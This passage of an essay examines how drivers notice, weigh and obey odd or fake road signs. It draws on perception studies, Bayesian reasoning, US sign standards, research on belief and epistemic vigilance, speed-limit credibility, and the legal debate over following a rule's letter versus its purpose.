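A very surprising sign may still be true. A genuine flood warning may be as rare as a prank, so deciding which to believe takes a separate calculation. In the formula, surprise is purely a matter of degree, but this may not be true for people. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Wu, Merrick and Gweon, 2024) found that infants looked longer when an experimenter drew an improbable ball from a box of red and white ones, which is consistent with the formula. But *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2024) found, in 335 children aged two and three, that they learned better after impossible events than after possible ones. If adults are similar, a limit of 900 km/h may strike them differently from a message that is merely very unusual.

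The formula also assumes that the observer has registered the sign. If a driver had given the motorway limit a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, the 100 km/h signs should have produced about 10 bits of surprise, but they produced none in the 14 drivers who never registered the new number.

### Why some odd signs stand out and others go unseen

A strong expectation can make a driver look more closely at an odd sign, or it can stop the driver from processing the sign at all. Brain studies suggest that surprise comes fairly late in perception, which would help explain how both can happen. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants* reports that 12-month-olds' brains showed an early boost in response to expected events and responded to unexpected events only later. Liu and colleagues scanned 49 adults as they watched events designed for infant experiments. Early visual areas responded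 no differently to the unexpected events, but areas involved in goal-directed attention responded more strongly. Neither study involved driving, but both fit the idea that people have to process something quite far before it can surprise them. Unlike an infant facing a small stage, a driver has a whole street to watch and may look at a sign for only a fraction of a second, which may be too short to process it that far.

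How long the driver looks therefore probably matters. Martens reports a strong correlation between the length of a glance and whether the driver responded, and Borowsky and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern. But the correlation doesn't show that longer glances cause detection, because a driver who has spotted something odd will also keep looking at it.

Martens also thinks it matters how routine the task is. In her model, drivers doing something new take in whatever is in the scene, and tend to miss things only because there is too much to take in. In tasks they know well, such as giving way, their expectations can be strong enough to make them miss any signal that doesn't fit. The model fits the give-way experiment well, but Martens based it partly on such experiments, so they can't independently test it.

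Making a sign flash doesn't seem to help drivers notice that it has changed. Harms and Brookhuis (2017), in *Traffic management*, showed 255 people a video of a motorway 13 times before changing the speed limit in it. Flashing amber lights and a moving wave on the signs made people worse at noticing the change. Perhaps they looked at the lights instead of the number.

Experience with a sign that changes may help drivers more. *Don't shoot the messenger* (Harms, Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 2019) reports the 32-person simulator experiment that Bakhsh Kelarestaghi and colleagues cite on messages unrelated to traffic. A large electronic board over the motorway showed a changing series of advertisements and a safety slogan to half of the drivers and stayed blank for the rest. On the ninth drive, it showed everyone a message that the road ahead was closed and that they should take the nearest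 exit.

In the advertisement group, 81 percent of drivers took the exit, compared with 75 percent in the blank-board group, a difference small enough to be chance. The blank-board group slowed sharply as they approached the message, while the advertisement group barely slowed. All the drivers in the advertisement group had come to expect that the text could change, so they may have been used to reading it. That could be why a roadworks board, which shows changing messages, is a good place for a prank. A fixed metal sign with the same words might get less attention.

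Harms and colleagues also found that people can obey a sign and then be unable to say what it showed. Of the 13 drivers in the advertisement group who took the exit, four recalled an advertisement when asked during the next drive what the board had shown. All four later recognised that they had seen the closure message, so the memory was there but hard to retrieve. This weakens any study that relies on drivers' reports, including parts of Charlton and Starkey's and the one on speed limits, but not the give-way experiment, where the evidence of failure was the driving itself.

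No experiment has yet varied all these conditions with an absurd sign, so nobody can reliably predict which absurd signs drivers will notice. The best guess is that a driver will take in an odd sign if it stands where signs normally stand, its content usually changes or matters to the task, and the driver has enough time to look at it.

### Driving past without disbelieving

In Martens and Fox's experiment, 10 of the 12 drivers failed to process a new, valid give-way sign and drove past it as if they had priority. If the sign had been a prankster's fake, the same behaviour would have seemed to show good judgement. Harms (2020), in *Information along familiar routes*, likewise argues that drivers may fail to follow real traffic information even when they are willing to.

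Respondents to the zombie survey had read the message, but it's less certain that the drivers in stories from the road had read theirs. If nobody near Dallas obeyed the sign telling commuters to go home, some drivers may have laughed at it and others may never have read it.

Similarly, a driver watching the people on the crossing may stop without reading the "Proceed" placard beside them. That would protect the pedestrians just as well, but the driver wouldn't have made any judgement about the sign, and could also miss a road worker's genuine "Stop" board.

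Drivers' expectations also don't protect them from a forger who knows where signs belong, because drivers look to the right out of habit, regardless of who put the sign there.

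## How drivers weigh a sign against the scene

A driver who has read an odd sign still has to decide whether to believe it. In a context check, the driver weighs the sign together with what they know about how roads normally work and the people, cars and cones they can see nearby. Probability theory has a rule for combining this evidence. Drivers don't do this calculation on the road, but the rule shows what a well-informed driver should conclude, and therefore which mistakes are reasonable.

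### The sign as evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. In this form, the rule is:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before seeing it × (chance of the sign if the claim is true ÷ chance of the sign if the claim is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the sign supports its claim. If the sign appears as often when the claim is false as when it is true, the ratio is 1 and the driver learns nothing about the claim from the sign.

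Suppose 1 road in 1,000 is closed on a given day. If a road is closed, the chance that its entrance has a "Road closed" sign is 0.9. If it is open, the chance is 1 in 100,000, since pranksters and forgetful road crews are rare. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.00001, or 90,000. Suppose a "Zombies ahead" sign has the same ratio, but the prior chance of zombies is one in a trillion, which overstates the real chance. All these figures are illustrative.

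| | "Road closed" | "Zombies ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the sign | 1 to 999 | about 1 to 1 trillion |
| Likelihood ratio | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Odds after the sign | about 90 to 1 | about 1 to 11 million |
| Probability that the claim is true | about 99% | about 0.00001% |

The two signs are equally strong evidence. A closure is uncommon but plausible, so one sign is enough to make it nearly certain. Zombies are so improbable to begin with that they remain unbelievable even after the sign multiplies their odds by 90,000.

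The first result depends heavily on how rare false signs are. If 1 open road in 1,000 had a sign that a crew had left behind, the likelihood ratio would fall to 900 and the chance of a real closure to about 47 percent.

The driver can weigh the rest of the scene in the same way. Suppose cars are streaming out of the road, and this is 90 times as likely if the road is open. The odds that it is closed then fall from 90 to 1 to about even. But a driver can combine evidence this way only when the pieces are independent. Whoever broke into the roadworks signs in Austin changed two of them. A driver who passed both should not have counted the second as new evidence of zombies, because one prankster could have changed both.

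### Why "Go" needs more proof than "Stop"

As with any doubtful sign, the right response also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless wait, again an illustrative figure. Going is then better only if *q*, the probability that the way is clear, is greater than 10,000 / 10,001, or about 0.9999.

The probability *q* is about the road, not the sign. When people are crossing in plain view, *q* is practically zero, even if the "Proceed" sign is genuine.

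The placard could matter more if a parked van hid half the crossing. Suppose the driver thinks the hidden half is as likely to be clear as not. The placard would justify going only if it were 10,000 times as likely to appear when the crossing is clear as when it isn't. A stranger's placard is far less reliable than that, so the driver should creep forward and look.

Drivers need far less evidence to justify stopping. Suppose the chance of a hidden danger round the next bend is 1 in 100,000, and a hand-painted "Stop" board is only 20 times as likely to appear when there is a danger as when there isn't. The board raises the chance of danger to about 1 in 5,000. The driver can still be 99.98 percent sure that nothing is wrong, but should stop, because with the harms assumed here, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 in 10,000. On a motorway, where a sudden halt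 might do 100 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold would be about 1 in 100, and the same board would not justify stopping.

If drivers weigh evidence roughly like this, they should heed an odd "Stop" and refuse an odd "Go". Neither Bakhsh Kelarestaghi and colleagues nor Waniek and colleagues tested this in their surveys. The closest they came was the zombie message, which said "run". More respondents expected to slow down than to speed up. That fits the prediction, but they could also have expected to slow down out of curiosity, and "run" is a strange way to tell a motorist to accelerate.

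The navigation incidents that Lin and colleagues collected count somewhat against the prediction. Some of those drivers followed instructions that amounted to an odd "Go" into serious danger. They may not have noticed anything odd, in which case they would not have considered how bad a collision would be. A direct test would be to show drivers the same board in the same place and change only the word on it.

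### What makes a sign look valid

Road authorities make genuine signs easier to recognise by standardising their shapes and colours. The US national rules are in the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices. The current edition, *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), allows only stop signs to be octagons and only "Yield" signs to be triangles pointing down. Diamonds are for warnings, while rectangles may carry rules, directions or warnings. Colours also indicate a sign's type, such as orange for temporary traffic control and brown for recreational sites. The manual reserves coral and light blue for future uses. A later revision did not change the rules on shape and colour, according to FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes*.

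These rules help a driver recognise the type of sign before reading the words and judge whether it is genuine. A square stop sign is much more likely to come from a prankster or a worried parent than from a highway department. The same is true of a sign with a web address, hashtag, telephone number or scannable code, because the manual generally bans these from signs that face drivers.

Unfamiliar wording is weaker evidence that a sign is fake than the wrong shape, colour or material. FHWA lets state and local agencies write new messages when no standard one fits, and warns that drivers may find some of them unclear. The agencies must still use the shape and colour of standard signs of the same type, so drivers have more reason to trust a strange message on a sign that meets those requirements than a familiar message on cardboard.

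The manual also calls uniform position essential. Wisconsin's transport department, WisDOT, says in its own edition that uniform rules should meet road users' "needs and expectancy". Experienced drivers rely on position, to the point of missing signs on the unexpected side. How a sign is mounted is a less useful cue at roadworks. A permanent sign normally stands on a fixed post at a regulated height, but a genuine temporary sign may sit on a low portable stand, and so may a prankster's.

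These cues help drivers judge whether a sign is genuine only to the extent that they are hard to copy. Someone who hacks an electronic sign doesn't have to copy anything, because the sign already has the right shape, colour, mounting and position. Drivers can then reject the message only because of its content.

A genuine sign can also be out of date, so FHWA requires agencies to remove signs when the conditions that called for them end. This rule helps keep false signs rare, and the "Road closed" example shows why that matters. If agencies often broke the rule, drivers would have good reason to trust every sign less.

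The manual has an exception for signs that human drivers can't readily see. These may carry scannable codes for pedestrians, people in parked vehicles and automated driving systems. A passing driver couldn't tell if such a code was wrong.

### When two signs disagree

Roadworks often require a different rule from the usual one, such as a speed limit of 30 where the permanent sign shows 50. *Chapter 6G. TTC Zone Regulatory Signs*, the American manual's chapter on rules in temporary traffic control zones, tells road agencies to remove or cover the permanent sign and put up a temporary one. Under FHWA rules, the public body in charge of the road is responsible for temporary signs, or the owner if the road is private but open to the public.

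If the agency does its job, drivers never see both signs. When they do, someone has probably made one of two mistakes. The crew may have forgotten to cover the 50, in which case the 30 is valid, or it may have finished the work and left the 30 behind.

The temporary sign is newer and more specific, which favours the 30, but crews sometimes forget to collect temporary signs. The scene usually helps a driver decide. Cones, machinery and people at work make it much more likely that the 30 still applies, while fresh tarmac and an empty road suggest that the sign was left behind. If the driver is still unsure, 30 is normally the safer choice, because obeying it needlessly would waste a little time, while ignoring it could kill a worker.

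Weighing the consequences of a mistake helps less when signs contradict each other. If a "No left turn" sign is next to a compulsory left-turn arrow, neither choice is obviously the cautious one. The driver has to look for other evidence, such as road markings, oncoming traffic or what the car in front does.

### Whether people believe what they read first

Bayes' rule describes a person who weighs a claim and then decides how far to believe it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people instead believe a claim as soon as they understand it, and reject it afterwards if they have the time and attention. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) traces this idea to Spinoza and contrasts it with Descartes's view that people can understand an idea without yet accepting or rejecting it. The paper compares the mind to a library that tags only fiction, so a new novel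 looks like fact until a librarian has read it.

To test the idea, they told 35 students that they would learn words of the Hopi language. The students saw 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi words were nonsense. After most of the statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone then interrupted the students, and they had to press a button as fast as they could.

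In a later test, the interruption made little difference for true statements, which students identified correctly 55 percent of the time without it and 58 percent with it. For false statements, the figure fell from 55 to 35 percent. Students mistook 33 percent of false statements for true ones with an interruption and 21 percent without one. Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so these percentages are rough.

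Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone found a similar effect in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). People read reports about a criminal defendant, in which false statements were labelled as false, and then recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to watch a stream of numbers for the digit 5 while they read. These distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. Readers without the extra task recommended an average of 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, gives some of these figures.

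These results don't show that drivers, who are usually busy, believe every sign they read, even briefly. Gilbert and colleagues chose nonsense words like "twyrin" so that participants couldn't already know what they meant, but a driver who reads a sign about zombies already knows that there aren't any.

*You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008) therefore repeated the experiment with statements about real things. The 36 participants had firm knowledge about some of them, such as "Soft soap is edible", and little about others, such as "Toothpaste contains sulphur". When participants knew little, interrupting them reduced their accuracy on false statements from 55 to 45 percent, much as Gilbert would predict. When they had firm knowledge, their accuracy fell only from 83 to 79 percent. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so the interruption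 may still have had a small effect.

In their second experiment, Richter and colleagues used only statements about which people had firm knowledge and gave no labels. They asked some of the 38 participants to remember whether each statement was true and the rest only to memorise them. Accuracy was 82 percent with or without interruptions, and the instructions made no clear difference. People seem to check what they read against what they know even when nobody asks them to.

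A third experiment tested for this checking in a task that didn't involve judging truth. Thirty-two people read three-word statements one word at a time and judged whether a word was spelled correctly. When the last word was spelled correctly, they took an average of 744 milliseconds to answer "yes" if the statement was true and 893 if it was false. The falsehood apparently prompted a "no" that interfered with answering "yes". "No" answers were also slower after false statements, but only by 46 milliseconds. The words in the false statements were about as closely associated as those in the true ones, so unusual word pairs probably don't explain the delay.

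This fast check also depends on what a person believes, whether or not the belief is correct. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, gave 84 people a similar task with claims about disputed subjects such as cannabis and vegan diets. The participants judged whether the last word of each claim was blue. On average, they took 523 milliseconds to answer "yes" after false claims and 473 after true ones. But when a false claim fitted the person's own opinion, there was no significant delay. Another experiment with 226 people showed the same pattern after controlling for what they knew. By analogy, a driver who has heard that the council is about to dig up a street may accept a fake "Road closed" board there without hesitating.

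Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about whether people believe a claim before they evaluate it. *Belief*, a recent defence of Gilbert's position, holds that believing is automatic and that rejecting a claim often takes serious effort. For a driver, the difference matters mainly if a brief belief lasts long enough to act on. Both sides can accept that people are vulnerable to false claims when they know nothing relevant, and drivers usually know no more about whether a particular road is closed than the students knew about twyrins.

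People give more weight to the source when a claim is uncertain. In *When does source information help?* (2020), readers were more likely to rate a statement as true when it came from a competent source, and the effect was much larger for uncertain statements than for clearly true or false ones. We should expect this from Bayes' rule, because the same evidence shifts a probability most when it starts near the middle. An official-looking sign should therefore affect a driver's belief in a road closure much more than their belief in zombies. Judging whether the person who put up a sign has any authority is a separate skill.

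### Errors that fit the theme

People often fail to use knowledge they have. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although many of them know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of which contained an error of this kind. They warned the students that some questions might be unanswerable and offered "can't say" as an answer to every question. The students still answered 49 percent of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. In a second experiment, 200 people online did so 53 percent of the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked them directly for each fact, such as who took the animals on the Ark. For questions where people knew the fact, the rate was still 52 percent.

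In a third experiment, some of the 315 participants gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. They fell for 8.1 of the 20 faulty questions on average, compared with 9.6 for those with no money at stake. Both groups wrongly rejected about two in 20 sound questions. Wanting to get the answer right evidently isn't enough, which casts doubt on the idea that drivers will notice a bad instruction because their safety depends on it.

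The main explanation is that people check only for a rough match between the question and what they remember. Moses is a bearded Old Testament figure with a connection to water, so he is close enough to Noah. Speckmann and Unkelbach mention an earlier experiment in which the illusion disappeared when the question named Nixon instead. Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) lists a Dutch study in which people missed 29 percent of substitutes closely related to the right word and 16 percent of less related ones.

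Barton and Sanford's 1993 experiments, also in that table, show how much the setting matters. Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. Between 73 and 93 percent noticed the problem when it was a bicycle crash, depending on the wording, but only 26 to 46 percent did when it was a plane crash. Burial fits a plane crash so well that most readers didn't stop to think about the word "survivors".

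Attention can reduce the illusion. In a French-language study that Büttner lists, people missed 13.5 percent of errors when the wrong word was underlined and 31.7 percent when another word was. In a Dutch one, stressing accuracy reduced missed errors from 32.9 to 18.3 percent. People caught 62 percent of errors when they only had to look for them and 40 percent when they also had to answer the questions, though some of that gap may be because the first group was more willing to call any question faulty. Drivers are closer to the second group, because they read signs while doing something else.

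All these experiments used sentences, and none involved driving. If the same thing happens on the road, drivers would probably notice that a zombie warning is wrong, as readers notice Nixon on the Ark, but miss the error when an arrow sends traffic into the wrong lane at roadworks, as readers miss Moses. Drivers expect arrows and lane changes among the cones, so they may not check where this one leads. The "Proceed" placard might also work better if the person holding it wore a reflective jacket and stood beside a hole in the road.

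### When the check works

A context check is most reliable when the driver has firm knowledge that contradicts the sign, as with the limit of 900 km/h. Richter and colleagues' results suggest that people can reject such a sign quickly and without trying.

The contradiction in the "Proceed" placard case is visible, so it should be easier to catch than the Moses error, which people could find only by searching their memories. But a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so if the placard becomes readable 40 metres away, the driver has less than three seconds to read it, look at the crossing and brake.

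A neighbour's well-made "Road closed" board fools drivers because nothing they know or see contradicts it. The navigation device's instruction at the roundabout did conflict with the scene, but it matched well enough that the driver would have had to look closely at the exit to notice.

Slowing down gives the driver more time to look closely and often lets them see more of the scene. But on a fast road with traffic close behind, the driver may have to act on a first impression.

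## Who may give orders on the road

A driver's first impression of an instruction includes who is giving it. A police officer can stop traffic by raising a hand, but a passer-by who did the same might get only puzzled looks. Most drivers know this without being able to cite the law behind it.

### Which instruction comes first

Under the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), an international treaty, drivers must promptly obey authorised officials directing traffic, even when a sign, light, road marking or traffic rule requires something else. Signs, lights and markings override the general rules of the road. Lights also override signs that regulate priority, so a green light cancels the give-way sign beside it but not a "No entry" sign. A simpler list for Swedish learner drivers, in ikorkort.nu's *In what order should traffic instructions be followed?*, puts police officers first, then traffic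 signals, road signs and general rules.

The ranking roughly follows how well each source's orders can reflect current conditions. Legislators write general rules for every road, and an engineer chooses a sign for one particular place. A traffic light changes during the day, but only the officer can see that a lorry has just shed its load.

Even an officer's signal to stop doesn't apply to every driver. The convention recommends that one arm raised upright mean stop for everyone except drivers who can no longer stop safely and those already on the junction. Arms stretched out sideways should stop only traffic that would cross the line of the arms.

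The convention doesn't define an authorised official, so national law determines whether a road worker counts as one. In the United States, workers who control traffic at roadworks usually hold a paddle that reads "Stop" on one side and "Slow" on the other. British workers' boards read "Stop" and "Go". Drivers obey both, but they also understand that the authority belongs to the job, and that a worker walking home in the same jacket has no authority to stop cars at the next junction.

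A stranger with a "Proceed" placard has no authority to direct traffic, and even an official's authority has limits. The convention places officials' instructions above traffic regulations, including its rule that road users must avoid endangering people. Read literally, it would let an officer cancel that rule by waving a car into a group of pedestrians. A sensible driver would instead assume that the officer hadn't seen the pedestrians or was waving at someone else.

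### Trust and vigilance

Drivers can't check the credentials of whoever put up a sign, so they need another basis for trusting it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people have a set of mental mechanisms that protect them against misinformation from others. People gain enormously from what others tell them, but a speaker may do best by saying whatever produces the desired effect, true or not. Since people keep communicating despite this risk, Sperber and colleagues infer that they judge whom and what to believe well enough to benefit, on average, from listening.

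This vigilance covers both the content of a message and its source. A context check mostly concerns the content. A reliable source is competent, meaning it has the right information, and benevolent, meaning it intends to share it. A resident who puts out a fake "Road closed" board knows whether the street is open but wants to mislead drivers. A road crew that forgot to remove its board means no harm, but its information is out of date.

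People who make a request also claim enough authority to expect others to comply. Listeners can understand the request but reject that claim. For example, a driver can read a "Proceed" sign, know what the person holding it wants, and stay put.

In the experiments that Sperber and colleagues review, three-year-olds preferred informants who were well-meaning and had been accurate before, and four-year-olds could predict that a dishonest informant would say something false. When adults saw a face for a tenth of a second, their ratings of its trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Such quick judgements aren't necessarily accurate, and even trained people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, but a driver reading a road sign doesn't even have a face to judge.

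Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, argues more broadly in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool by default. He argues that propaganda and advertising change far fewer minds than most people think, and that people who can't evaluate a message tend to fall back on what they already believed. If so, distraction should make a driver more stubborn rather than more gullible. Drivers who missed a new give-way sign did carry on as before, but they had hardly processed the sign, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether they would have believed it.

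Timothy Levine, who studies deception, disagrees about the default. In *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), he argues that people presume others are honest, usually without thinking about it, and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a claim that conflicts with known facts. In experiments, people correctly tell lies from truths about 54 percent of the time on average, when guessing would give 50. Levine thinks the presumption is still a good policy, because most people are honest most of the time and constant suspicion would do more harm than an occasional deception.

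Sperber and colleagues had already answered an older version of this view, which they trace to the philosopher Thomas Reid and to Gilbert's experiments with invented Hopi words. They ask how people could recognise the circumstances that call for suspicion unless they were already watching for them. They compare communication to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust strangers not to knock them over, but they track where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody looks drunk or aggressive.

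They also doubt that the Hopi experiments show much about messages that matter. Nothing follows from learning that a "Monishna" isn't a star, so the students had no reason to try to remember it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance.

This reply narrows the dispute but doesn't fully settle it. Sperber and colleagues accept that people may lean towards believing what they hear, and that this could be reasonable. People who check what they hear but rarely find anything wrong would behave much like people who presume honesty and rarely abandon that presumption. Both theories predict that drivers will reject a limit of 900 km/h and accept a well-made "Road closed" board. Their predictions might differ for a driver who has only a faint reason for doubt,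 but nobody seems to have tested that on the road.

### What other drivers do

Drivers who are unsure about a sign can watch the cars ahead. If five cars in a row turn off at a "Road closed" board, the board is probably genuine, because some of those drivers may know the street or have seen the closure.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether the drivers decided separately. Suppose a driver who decides alone is three times as likely to turn off when the road is closed as when it is open. Five separate decisions then multiply the odds of a closure by 3⁵, or 243. If the last four drivers followed the first, all five cars multiply the odds by only 3. Someone at the back of the queue can't easily tell whether the drivers ahead decided separately, and by joining makes the evidence look stronger to the next driver. Economists call this an information cascade. Because of it, a resident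 with a fake board may need to fool only the first driver or two.

Other drivers' conduct can also show what is customary, but that doesn't establish what is valid. *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* reports that 43 percent of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, as did 44 percent on motorways. The BBC's *Drivers prone to speeding on 20mph roads, figures suggest* puts the figure for 20 mph roads at 76 percent. These figures come from free-flowing roads without junctions, bends, speed bumps or cameras, so they probably overstate speeding elsewhere, especially on 20 mph streets, many of which have bumps.

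A newcomer watching traffic on one of these streets would see that few people keep to 20, but would be wrong to conclude that the sign was fake. The drivers passing it presumably know it is genuine. The first premise of the argument for copying drivers was that they resist absurd signs and obey valid ones, and the second half is plainly too generous.

### Limits that don't fit the road

Speed limits show what drivers do when they accept a sign's authority but doubt its good sense. *Towards credible speed limits* (2012), in which the Dutch road safety institute SWOV summarises several of its studies, calls a limit credible if it matches the impression that the road and the traffic give. A 60 km/h limit isn't credible on a road that looks as if the limit should be 80, or vice versa.

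For one of these studies, Goldenbeld, van Schagen and Drupsteen showed almost 600 Dutch drivers photographs of 27 places on rural roads. The limit was 80 km/h at all of them, but the researchers didn't mention it. The drivers said how fast they would like to go and what limit they would consider safe, and the researchers used the gap between these answers and 80 to measure the limit's credibility. The answers depended on whether there was a bend, how far ahead the driver could see, how wide the road was, and whether there were buildings or trees beside it.

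Younger drivers, thrill-seekers and people with more speeding fines thought higher limits were safe. Much the same features of the road influenced all drivers, though fewer of them affected younger ones. SWOV concludes that a road authority can make a limit more credible to every driver, though not equally credible to all.

A simulator experiment then tested whether a speed limit's credibility affects how fast people drive. As SWOV (2006) describes it, 41 people drove the same rural route twice, first without speed limit signs and then with them. About half had an electronic speed assistant on the second drive, so the results on credibility alone come from some 20 people. Their first drive showed how fast they went on each road without a posted limit. On the second drive, they drove well above the limit on average where it was lower than that speed, stayed below it where it was higher, and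 came closest to it where it suited the road.

Yao, Carsten and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between risk perception, speed limit credibility and speed limit compliance*, put 34 drivers in a simulator on country roads with limits of 40, 50 and 60 mph. They measured the share of time that each driver kept to the limit, and separately how risky each road felt at each speed. Their model gives these estimates for a driver who felt no risk at all:

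| Speed limit | Share of time within the limit, curved road | Share of time within the limit, straight road |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 34% | 8% |
| 50 mph | 64% | 38% |
| 60 mph | 82% | 56% |

Each 10 points of perceived risk, on a scale from 0 to 100, added about two percentage points. Higher limits are easier to obey, but the same 40 mph sign had much less effect on a straight road than on a curved one.

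Yao and colleagues conclude that more credible speed limits improve compliance, but their evidence is mixed. Credibility ratings did not clearly predict whether drivers kept to the exact limit, but they did predict whether drivers went no more than 20 percent over it. The estimated probability of this was 24 percentage points higher for the most credible limit than for the least credible. Credibility therefore seems to discourage serious speeding more than slight speeding.

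They also estimate that a driver would have a 35 percent chance of obeying a limit with no credibility, and suggest that some people simply obey limits. That estimate is less reliable than it seems, because this part of the analysis included only limits that the group as a whole had found appropriate.

Drivers who judge a sign by whether it makes sense will dismiss a limit of 900 km/h, but they may also ignore a valid limit of 30 km/h because they can't see the reason for it. Drivers often see limits that don't seem to fit the road. When researchers checked the road networks of three Dutch regions, about 70 percent did not have a credible limit, according to SWOV. On 30 and 60 km/h roads, the limit often seemed too low for the road, usually because the road was long, straight and smooth and had nothing to slow drivers down.

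SWOV warns that drivers who meet too many such limits will lose trust in speed limits generally. Vervet and rhesus monkeys can be more selective. In experiments that Sperber and colleagues cite, they stopped acting on alarm calls from an individual that had repeatedly given false ones. Drivers rarely know who set a particular limit, so they can't distrust one careless council and keep trusting the rest.

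One remedy is to state the reason for the limit on the sign. Some German and French signs add a word for environmental protection or pollution to a low motorway limit, and SWOV's *What are credible speed limits* also suggests "School area". The reason must be believable too, but it gives drivers something to consider besides how the road looks.

### When the letter of a rule defeats its purpose

A driver who knows what a rule is for can recognise when following it would be pointless or harmful. Legal philosophers have a famous dispute about such cases. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. He argued that the word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, so the rule plainly covers a car. In doubtful cases, such as roller skates, a judge has to consider more than the word itself.

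Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) with the case of a working military lorry that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The lorry is a vehicle, but it is hard to believe anyone wrote the rule to keep out memorials. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger who nods off sitting upright while waiting for a late train breaks the rule as worded, but a man who has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow and is still awake doesn't. Fuller thought the man with the blanket was much closer to doing what the rule was meant to prevent, and that we can't understand even ordinary words in a rule without considering the rule's purpose.

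A follower of Hart can answer that the rule does cover the lorry but the town should make an exception. Similarly, one driver might think "Proceed" doesn't apply while people are crossing, and another might think it applies but safety outweighs it. Both would stop, but the difference matters more in court, where someone who knowingly broke a valid rule may need a better excuse than someone the rule never applied to.

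In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida tested how ordinary people judge whether someone has broken a rule, using cases that went against the rule's text or its purpose. Both affected people's judgements, and the text had more influence overall. But purpose mattered more in conditions that favoured a quick judgement, while careful thought made people stick more closely to the text.

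That is mildly encouraging for a driver who has three seconds to respond to a placard. However, the participants were judging other people's conduct and risked nothing themselves, whereas a driver who ignores a sign may face a fine, an angry official or a collision.

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people whether it would be acceptable to jump a queue in various situations. People's judgements reflected such things as how much the queue-jumper would gain, how much the people waiting would lose, and what would happen if everyone in that position did the same.

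The same considerations apply to a temporary traffic light that is stuck on red. A driver who goes through it after 20 seconds gains very little, and the light would be useless if everyone did so. A driver who has waited 20 minutes and can clearly see that the road is empty saves a lot of time by going through carefully, and traffic lights would work just as well if everyone made an exception that rare.

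Purpose also explains why an officer can overrule a red light but can't make it acceptable to run someone over. Officials have this power so they can keep traffic moving safely when the usual signals don't suit the situation. An order to drive into pedestrians would defeat that purpose, and so would the "Proceed" placard, whoever is holding it.

But drivers can be wrong about what a rule is for. Someone who thinks a 30 km/h limit protects schoolchildren will see no point in it at midnight, but the council may have set it so that residents can sleep. Reading a sign by its purpose is safest when it makes the driver more careful than the sign requires, as at the crossing. When it lets the driver go faster or ignore a prohibition, it is more likely to be an excuse.

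### Deference to apparent authority

People sometimes focus so much on who is giving an order that they fail to judge the order itself. Schneier on Security distinguishes who is making a request from what is appropriate in a given role, and observes that people may follow a superior's orders even when they think the orders break the rules.

The essay mentions a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s and claimed to be a police officer. During long calls, he persuaded managers to strip-search employees. Nothing about the request was plausible. The managers had far more time to think than a driver does, and could have hung up and called the police.

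These calls are some evidence against the view that people are hard to fool. Its defenders can point out that the news covers successful frauds but not the managers who hang up. Unlike a placard, a caller can also answer doubts as they arise and gradually build trust. Schneier on Security holds that most people can spot a scam most of the time, and that successful scams often work by slowly changing the victim's understanding of the situation.

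In a field experiment, researchers see the refusals as well as the successes. For *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974), Leonard Bickman had experimenters dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stop people in the street and ask them to pick up a paper bag, give a stranger a dime or move away from a bus stop. People complied more with the guard than with the other two, although a guard has no special authority over litter or other people's change.

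In a second experiment, the guard's influence didn't depend on whether he stayed to watch, so fear of his reaction is unlikely to explain it. Bickman also gave students questionnaires about the three figures, and they didn't see the guard as having more power or legitimacy than the other two. People may therefore underestimate how much a uniform affects them, which is another reason to be careful with surveys about what drivers would do. But the requests were small and mostly harmless, so the experiment doesn't show that people would obey a guard if doing so put them in danger.

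Drivers have better reasons to defer to a uniform than Bickman's pedestrians did, because the law requires them to obey officials promptly. The *Convention on Road Traffic* also requires officials directing traffic to be easy to identify from a distance, day and night. In practice, drivers identify them largely by their clothes, which anyone can buy. An impostor would need equipment and some skill to put up a convincing false traffic light, but might get drivers to ignore a real one by putting on a reflective jacket and waving them through confidently.

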